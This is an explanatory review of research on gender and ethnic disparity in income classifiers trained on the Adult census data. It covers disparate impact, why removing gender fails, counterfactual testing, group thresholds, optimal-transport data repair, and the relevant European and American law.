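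A threshold does not always widen the gap. If 30 of the men had a 90% chance of a high income, 30 of the women had a 60% chance, and everyone else had a 10% chance, the classifier would predict a high income for 30 people in each group. Its DI would be 1, although 34 men and 25 women had high incomes. Whether a threshold widens or narrows a gap depends on how many people in each group are on either side of it, and how far they are from it.

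In the Adult data, 11.6% of women and 31.5% of men have high incomes. Besse and colleagues point out that all their classifiers recognise low incomes more reliably than high ones, and that this imbalance is greater for women. In the 2022 article, a simplified decision tree missed 41% of the high-earning women and 38% of the high-earning men, a difference that was not significant. It wrongly predicted a high income for 1.6% of the low-earning women and 8.1% of the low-earning men. Together, these rates imply that it predicted high incomes for about 8.3% of women and 25.1% of men, so DI falls from 0.37 to 0.33. Wrong predictions of high income account for more of that fall than missed high earners do. Besse remarks that a bank using these predictions to decide loans would take more risks for men, even though the predictions were less accurate overall for men.

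The classifiers did badly by women even when the data contained equal numbers of men and women. The original file has twice as many men, so Besse and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16,192 randomly chosen men, to match the number of women, and the results hardly changed. The example with senior jobs suggests the same outcome, because removing half the men at random leaves the proportion with senior jobs at 40% and the chance of a high income in such a job at 60%. Equal numbers help when a classifier has seen too few members of a group to learn about them, as happens in face recognition. Here the classifier learned from thousands of women that few of them earn over $50,000.

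### Removing gender

The obvious safeguard is to withhold gender from the classifier. In both companion studies, this raised the DI of logistic regression from 0.25 to 0.27, a change well within sampling error, and left that of the random forest at 0.32. For ethnic origin, the 2018 figures rose from 0.51 to 0.56 for logistic regression and stayed at 0.58 for the random forest. In the 2020 experiments, removing gender barely changed the classifiers' disparity or accuracy.

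This happens because the file contains many proxies, variables that carry information about gender. In 2022, Besse found that women in the file work fewer hours a week and hold less senior jobs than men, although their education is similar. They are also more likely than men to have children but not live with a partner. He wonders whether the survey mainly questioned heads of household, which would make marital status an unusually good predictor of gender in this file.

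Besse and colleagues explain the result by saying that the algorithm reconstructs gender from the other variables. That is possible, but their experiment does not show it. The unchanged accuracy shows only that gender adds little to the information in the other variables. Hours of work predict income among both women and men, and men work longer hours, so a classifier that relies on hours will favour men even if it does not reconstruct gender. The two explanations call for different responses. If marital status matters only because it indicates gender, one can object to using it much as one would object to using gender. If hours matter because longer hours bring higher pay, removing them discards information relevant to the prediction.

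The 2018 preprint went further and concluded that women and non-Caucasian people can expect lower earnings at every level of education. Comparing disparate impact with and without the sensitive attributes cannot support this, because it does not compare people with the same education.

### Testing by swapping gender

Testing began as a way to catch human discrimination. Investigators send an employer two CVs that differ only in, say, the gender of the name, and see whether both get an interview. According to Besse and colleagues, French courts have accepted such evidence since 2006. Sociologists and economists send out many matched pairs to measure discrimination across labour and housing markets, and the French labour ministry periodically commissions such surveys.

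Testing a classifier is easier still, because one can change the gender in a record and run the classifier again. When Besse did this in 2022 with a logistic regression, he obtained a ratio of 0.90, apparently by comparing favourable predictions for the same people recorded as women and as men. That ratio passes the four-fifths standard, but the model's DI was 0.25, meaning that women received favourable predictions at a quarter of the rate men did.

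Suppose a classifier favours anyone who works long hours, as 20 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men do. Changing a person's gender in the record does not change their hours, so it changes no decisions. The classifier passes the test, yet its DI is 0.4. Any classifier that doesn't use gender as an input will pass, so a company that adopts the first safeguard automatically satisfies the second.

Matched CVs too hold qualifications and hours constant, so they miss any disparity that arises from those. They can detect discrimination by human employers because an employer sees the name on a CV and may react to it directly, which is what the investigators suspect. Testing is still useful for classifiers that take gender as an input. A ratio of 0.90 suggests that some people would have received a different prediction had the record given the other gender, and each of them would have a complaint that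 DI alone could not reveal.

Besse and colleagues also describe a classifier that passes the test by design. Train an ordinary classifier $f$ on all the variables, gender included. For each person with characteristics $x$, compute its decision twice, once for each gender, and keep the better one:

$$h(x) = \max\{f(x,0),\; f(x,1)\}.$$

The result depends only on $x$, so swapping gender cannot change it. Nobody loses a favourable decision that $f$ would have given, and some people gain one. With more than two groups, the method keeps the best decision across all of them.

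How much this helps depends on how heavily $f$ relied on gender itself. In an extended example, another 20 women and 30 men work medium hours, and $f$ favours everyone with long hours but only men with medium hours. It favours 20 women and 80 men, for a DI of 0.25. The new classifier also favours the women with medium hours, raising the DI to 0.5. The remaining gap comes entirely from hours. On the Adult data, Besse and colleagues found that this construction had little effect on the disparity or the errors, so their classifiers' direct use of gender can explain only a small part of the disparity.

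Besse and his colleagues warn that a company could use this construction to deceive an investigator who relies on testing. The company could not use it to deceive anyone who computed DI from the decisions that real people received. They suggest that a better test would change gender together with the characteristics that vary with it, such as hours. Later work pursues this idea with optimal transport.

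### What European law requires

According to the paper, the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, recommends removal. Loubes and Risser repeat the claim in their slides, *(Deep) Machine Learning Algorithms Bias & Explainability Challenges for Regulation*, and say that Article 22(4) defines a fair decision as one based on neither minority status nor sensitive data. Article 22(4) restricts fully automated decisions that use the "special categories" of personal data listed in Article 9, but it does not define a fair decision.

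Gender is not one of those categories. The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces, covers race and ethnicity, health, sexuality, union membership, political, religious and philosophical views, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. So the premise is wrong for gender, the only attribute Besse and colleagues removed in the 2020 experiments. It is closer to true for ethnic origin, although Article 9 has exceptions. Rules against treating women and men differently in lending or hiring come from equality law, and the GDPR's general rules still apply to gender as to any personal data.

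The paper also fails to distinguish between using a sensitive attribute to make decisions and using it to check them. A bank may withhold ethnic origin from its classifier and still keep it on file to check the decisions afterwards. If the bank has no record of ethnic origin, it cannot compute DI. Besse and colleagues themselves needed data on gender to show that removing gender from the classifier's inputs had failed.

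European legislators have since made such checks easier. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Commenting on the draft in 2022, Besse welcomed the provision because it avoided "a form of hypocrisy" and permitted direct measurement. He regretted that the draft did not say how to measure discrimination or what to do about a bias once it was found.

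The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* deleted Article 10(5) and moved its content to a new Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the new article has been in force since 27 July 2026. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can shut some groups out of a service.

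*Art. 4a AI Act*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, still lets an organisation use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The organisation must protect the sensitive data, restrict access to them and keep them from other parties. It must record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk class.

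The AI Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A separate package would amend the GDPR. It would add a legal ground for some processing of sensitive data in AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. In July 2026 the package still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

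### The case against the Adult data

In August 2021, the same month the paper appeared online, Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt published *Retiring Adult*, which argues that researchers should stop relying on this file. Ding and her co-authors rebuilt a larger version from the original census sources and found peculiarities that limit how far findings from the file generalize. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists dozens of studies that used it.

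One of these is the $50,000 cut-off, which far fewer women than men exceed. The standard file records only whether a person's income exceeds it, but Ding and her co-authors had the actual incomes. When they moved the cut-off, the measured disparities changed. The DI of 0.36 therefore applies only to the $50,000 cut-off. A cut-off near zero would give a DI close to 1, because almost everyone in both groups would exceed it. Amplification also varies with the cut-off, because it depends on how many people fall on each side of the classifier's threshold.

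They offered replacements drawn from more recent census surveys, with tasks on income, employment, health, transport and housing. These cover several years and every American state, so a researcher can check whether a result from one place or year holds in another. Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset*, part of the documentation for an open-source fairness toolkit, points users to these replacements.

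Researchers still use the old Adult file. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, lists it with COMPAS and the corrected German Credit data as the field's three de facto benchmark datasets, and reports results on both the old and new versions of Adult. In 2022, Besse called his own example a "toy" and hoped that the test environments planned under the AI Act would soon give researchers something more representative.

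## Methods that reduce the disparity: separate models, group thresholds and optimal transport

Withholding gender left the gap almost unchanged, so Besse and colleagues also tried two methods that use gender. They trained a separate classifier for each gender, and they also tried a single classifier with a lower threshold for women.

### Separate models

Separate training raised DI slightly for all three classifiers tested (logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting), with the smallest gain for gradient boosting, and hardly changed their accuracy. Garivier (2021), in *Which paths to achieve fairness in algorithmic decisions?*, reports figures from Besse's code for logistic regression. DI rose from 0.25 [0.21, 0.28] to 0.32 [0.28, 0.37], compared with 0.37 for the true incomes, while the error rate stayed near 16.5%.

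A logistic regression that includes gender can add or subtract a fixed amount for being a woman, but it must give an extra hour of work the same weight for everyone. Separate models for women and men remove that restriction. Gradient boosting does not have it, because its trees can already treat the same characteristic differently for women and men. Separate models therefore stop a simple classifier from amplifying the gap, but they leave the gap in the data unchanged.

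### A lower threshold for women

The second remedy keeps the threshold for a favourable decision at an estimated probability of 0.5 for men and lowers it for women. Besse and colleagues lower the women's threshold until DI on the training data is about 0.8, then apply it to new people. DI stayed close to 0.8 and accuracy fell a little. In Garivier's version, a threshold of 0.4 for women raised DI only to 0.33, while 0.15 raised it to 0.86 [0.80, 0.93] and increased the overall error rate from 16.5% to 18.6%. Only women's predictions changed, and women made up about a third of the sample, so their error rate rose by about six points.

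Aiming for exactly 0.8 is also risky, because a classifier whose true DI is 0.8 would pass the survey's test only about one time in twenty. Garivier's 0.86 is just high enough to pass with about 9,000 test records.

Overall accuracy obscures how many of women's approvals become false positives when DI is raised to 0.8. Suppose the classifier approves 30.4% of men, the share who earn over $50,000. It must then approve 24.3% of women, but only 10.9% of women earn that much, so at least 55% of women's approvals would be false positives (favourable predictions for people with low incomes). Real classifiers approve fewer men. Garivier's counts imply 27%, which lowers the minimum to about half. But real classifiers also miss many high-earning women, which pushes the actual share back up.

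In an unclear sentence, Besse and colleagues write that, for women, "more than half of the predictions that should have been false" came out true. They probably mean that more than half of the women's favourable predictions were wrong, as the earlier arithmetic would lead one to expect. Read literally, the sentence would mean that the classifier approved more than half of all low-earning women. That would be at least 45% of women, far more than a DI of 0.8 requires. Besse and colleagues warn that wrong favourable predictions could seriously harm whoever relies on the decisions.

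Besse gave a different argument for lower thresholds in 2022. His simplified decision tree had a false-positive rate of 8.1% for men and 1.6% for women. To equalise these rates, he trained separate models and lowered the women's threshold to 0.2 for the tree and 0.3 for a random forest. He reports that DI and the overall error rates also became more equal. He considers it somewhat paternalistic to object that correcting the gap would push women into excessive debt.

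His figures support a modest adjustment. They imply that 17% of the women's approvals were wrong, against 22% of the men's, so the approved women were slightly less risky. Equalising false-positive rates would require a much larger one. If the tree wrongly approved 8.1% of low-earning women, as it did low-earning men, at least 38% of women's approvals would be wrong. Even then, DI could not exceed 0.75 if men's approvals stayed the same, so Besse's argument does not justify a target of 0.8.

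### Whether the law allows it

American law restricts group thresholds. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores for women and men on employment tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans sex discrimination in lending. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), researchers at the lender Discover Financial Services conclude that the act rules out any remedy that explicitly considers protected status in training or prediction. This is a lender's interpretation, not a court's, but a lower threshold for women clearly does use gender explicitly. If the researchers are right, American lenders can use neither of the survey's remedies. They believe a lender may still estimate applicants' group membership to measure bias, and then adjust the model without using those estimates directly.

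European law is somewhat more permissive. The 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services bans sex discrimination in lending, but lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to sex. In employment, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted some preferences for equally qualified women, as long as employers still assess each candidate individually. It has rejected automatic priority, which a fixed lower threshold more closely resembles.

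### Repairing the data with optimal transport

Besse and colleagues mention a more advanced approach, which changes the data that a classifier receives so that women's and men's characteristics have the same distribution. They do not test it, although three of them helped to develop it.

If three women have scores of 10, 20 and 30 and three men have scores of 20, 40 and 60, optimal transport pairs each woman with a man so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible. Pairing by rank gives the smallest total, matching 10 with 20, 20 with 40 and 30 with 60, for a sum of 100 + 400 + 900 = 1,400. Each person's score then moves to the midpoint of their pair.

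| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 40, 60 |
| Repaired scores | 15, 30, 45 | 15, 30, 45 |
| Above 35 before repair | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Above 35 after repair | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The midpoints form the Wasserstein barycentre of the two groups, which is the distribution with the least total transport cost to both. If one group is larger, the barycentre lies closer to it.

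The repair preserves the ranking within each group but not across groups, so the woman with 30 now passes and the man with 40 now fails. On a single score, repair therefore has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. But repair is more general, because once the two distributions match, any classifier that uses only the repaired data will have a DI of 1, whoever trains it and for whatever purpose.

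In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman and co-authors proposed this repair, which averages the two groups' distributions one variable at a time. Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues justified it mathematically in *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory* (2019) and extended it to several variables at once. The extension matters because women and men can have identical distributions of hours and of education but differ in how often long hours and a degree go together. A preprint of the same work, by del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), contains the proofs and experiments.

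### What the theory guarantees

The guarantee on DI depends on the total variation distance $d$ between the groups. This is the largest gap in approval rates that any yes-or-no rule could produce from the data. If a classifier approves a share $a$ of women, it can approve at most $a+d$ of men, so

$$DI \geq \frac{a}{a+d} = \frac{1}{1+d/a}.$$

If 20% of women are approved, a distance $d$ of 0.05 guarantees a DI of at least 0.8. This distance also measures how well someone could guess gender from the data. The lowest possible error rate, averaged over women and men, is $(1-d)/2$, which equals 1/2 when $d=0$, the same as a coin toss.

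Total repair makes $d$ zero, but so would giving everybody the same score. The reason to choose the barycentre is accuracy. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the two groups' shares of the population, $W$ the transport distance between them (the square root of the average squared distance in the best pairing), and $K$ a limit on how sharply the chance of a good outcome changes with a person's characteristics. Del Barrio and colleagues bound the increase in the best achievable error rate by an expression that the barycentre makes as small as possible:

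$$2\sqrt{2}\,K\,\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1}\;W.$$

(Their own simplified version drops a factor of 2 and a square root.)

However, the bound covers only the errors added by changing people's characteristics, not those added by hiding their gender. Its proof assumes the classifier can still use gender alongside the repaired data, which would void the guarantee of parity. Suppose women and men had identical characteristics, but every man and no woman earned over $50,000. The repair would change nothing, so the bound would be zero. Yet a classifier with access to gender would make no mistakes, while one using only the repaired data could do no better than guess.

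### Partial repair

Because total repair can make predictions much less accurate, Feldman and co-authors also proposed geometric repair, which moves everyone's scores only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way. Del Barrio and colleagues show that the groups can remain perfectly distinguishable even after most of this move. For example, if one group's scores lie between −3 and −2 and the other's between 2 and 3, the two ranges only just touch when $\lambda = 0.8$.

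Their alternative, random repair, applies total repair to each person with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves their data unchanged. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most $1-\lambda$, and the error rate is a weighted average of the rates with and without total repair. In the example with six people, the woman with 30 passes if she is moved and the man with 40 passes if he is not, so the ratio of expected approval rates is $\lambda/(2-\lambda)$, which reaches 0.8 when $\lambda$ is about 0.89. The obvious objection is that a random draw can give two women with the same record different decisions.

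### Experiments on the Adult data

Del Barrio and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 27,325 people, then repaired the records of 2,500 others and classified them. They used only five numerical variables (age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours) because their procedure cannot handle categorical variables such as occupation or marital status. This restriction probably explains why DI is about 0.5 before repair, much higher than in the studies that used all the variables.

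When the groups differ in size, one person may have to be paired with several others. Del Barrio and colleagues compared averaging the destinations, which gives each person one repaired record, with splitting each person into several weighted copies.

| | Logistic regression: DI | Error | Random forest: DI | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.50 | 20.6% | 0.48 | 16.8% |
| One variable at a time | 0.94 | 21.3% | 1.09 | 21.5% |
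| All variables, averaged | 0.94 | 21.8% | 1.10 | 22.7% |
| All variables, split copies | 1.00 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% |

Splitting gave exact parity and the lowest errors of the three repairs. But a real applicant cannot receive several decisions at once, so a bank would have to pick one of the copies, perhaps at random.

The repair barely reduced the logistic regression's accuracy, partly because its error rate was already close to the roughly 24% that comes from predicting a low income for everyone. The random forest started well below that rate, and total repair removed about half of its advantage. The repair also doesn't clearly beat the cruder remedy of setting a lower threshold for women. Garivier's logistic regression with such a threshold had an error rate of 18.6% at a DI of 0.86, because it could use all the variables. The two test samples differ, but the comparison suggests that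 leaving out the categorical variables reduces accuracy more than the repair does.

Partial repair reduced the random forest's accuracy less. Del Barrio and colleagues looked for the $\lambda$ at which the confidence interval for DI reached 0.8. They seem to mean the upper end of the interval, which is a much weaker standard than Besse and colleagues' test. For logistic regression, this $\lambda$ was 0.3 with random repair (20.7% error) and 0.55 with geometric repair (21.4% error). For the random forest, it was 0.5 with both, and the error was 19.3% with random repair and 20.8% with geometric repair.

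### Finding a realistic counterpart

Optimal transport is also one way to carry out the better test that Besse and colleagues suggested, which changes a person's other characteristics along with gender. *FlipTest* (2019) uses a transport map to find each person's counterpart in the other group, then checks whether the classifier's decision changes.

In the example with six people, the counterpart of the woman who scores 30 is the man who scores 60. At a threshold of 35 she fails and he passes, so the test flags her. Changing only her gender would not flag her, because her score would stay at 30. Across the whole group, the share of women who fail while their counterparts pass, minus the share who pass while their counterparts fail, equals the gap in approval rates. The method links a group disparity to particular people, and it can reveal differences in both directions that cancel out in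 DI.

In case studies of predictive policing and hiring, *FlipTest* found examples of unfair behaviour that earlier tests had missed. It needs only the classifier's decisions, not its internal workings. However, a woman's male counterpart is only a statistical match, not the person she would have been as a man. If he works longer hours and gets a different decision, the hours may be the reason, and someone still has to judge whether that is fair.

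### New people, and newer methods

Every version of the repair requires a person's gender at the time of the decision, because it shifts women's and men's data differently. The Discover researchers list both Feldman's and Gordaliza's methods among those that American lenders cannot use.

The pairing covers only people already in the file, so a new woman with a score of 25 has no partner, and recalculating the whole pairing for each new applicant is slow. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, extend the existing pairing instead. They first give every possible score the repaired score of someone in the file, preserving order, so the new woman would get 30 or 45. They then smooth out the jumps so that people with nearly equal scores get nearly equal repaired scores. The method also works with several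 variables, using a generalised notion of order.

They tested it on the German Credit data, comparing borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones and repairing the credit amount. DI improved for at least one of three classifiers, and accuracy did not change. This shows that the extension can work on people outside the original file, but is weak evidence that it does so reliably.

Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, trains a neural network, BaryFM, to map each group's data to the barycentre. The trained network can map new people's data without solving the transport problem again, but it still needs their group label. Montesuma compared BaryFM with a dozen other ways of computing barycentres, fitting a logistic regression to the repaired data each time. On five variables from the Adult data, BaryFM raised DI from 0.51 to 1.01 and lowered accuracy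 from 80.8% to 79.7%. On COMPAS, it raised DI from 0.66 to 1.02 and lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 67.6%.

The average of 1.01 on the Adult data has a spread of ±0.17, which matters as much as the average for a bank that makes decisions with one trained model. An older method that computes the barycentre directly from the data points reached 1.02 ± 0.01 with 78.8% accuracy. Some of the other neural methods left most of the gap in place, and one lowered DI to 0.36. Montesuma also chose which version of BaryFM to report based on its fairness and accuracy results, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is.
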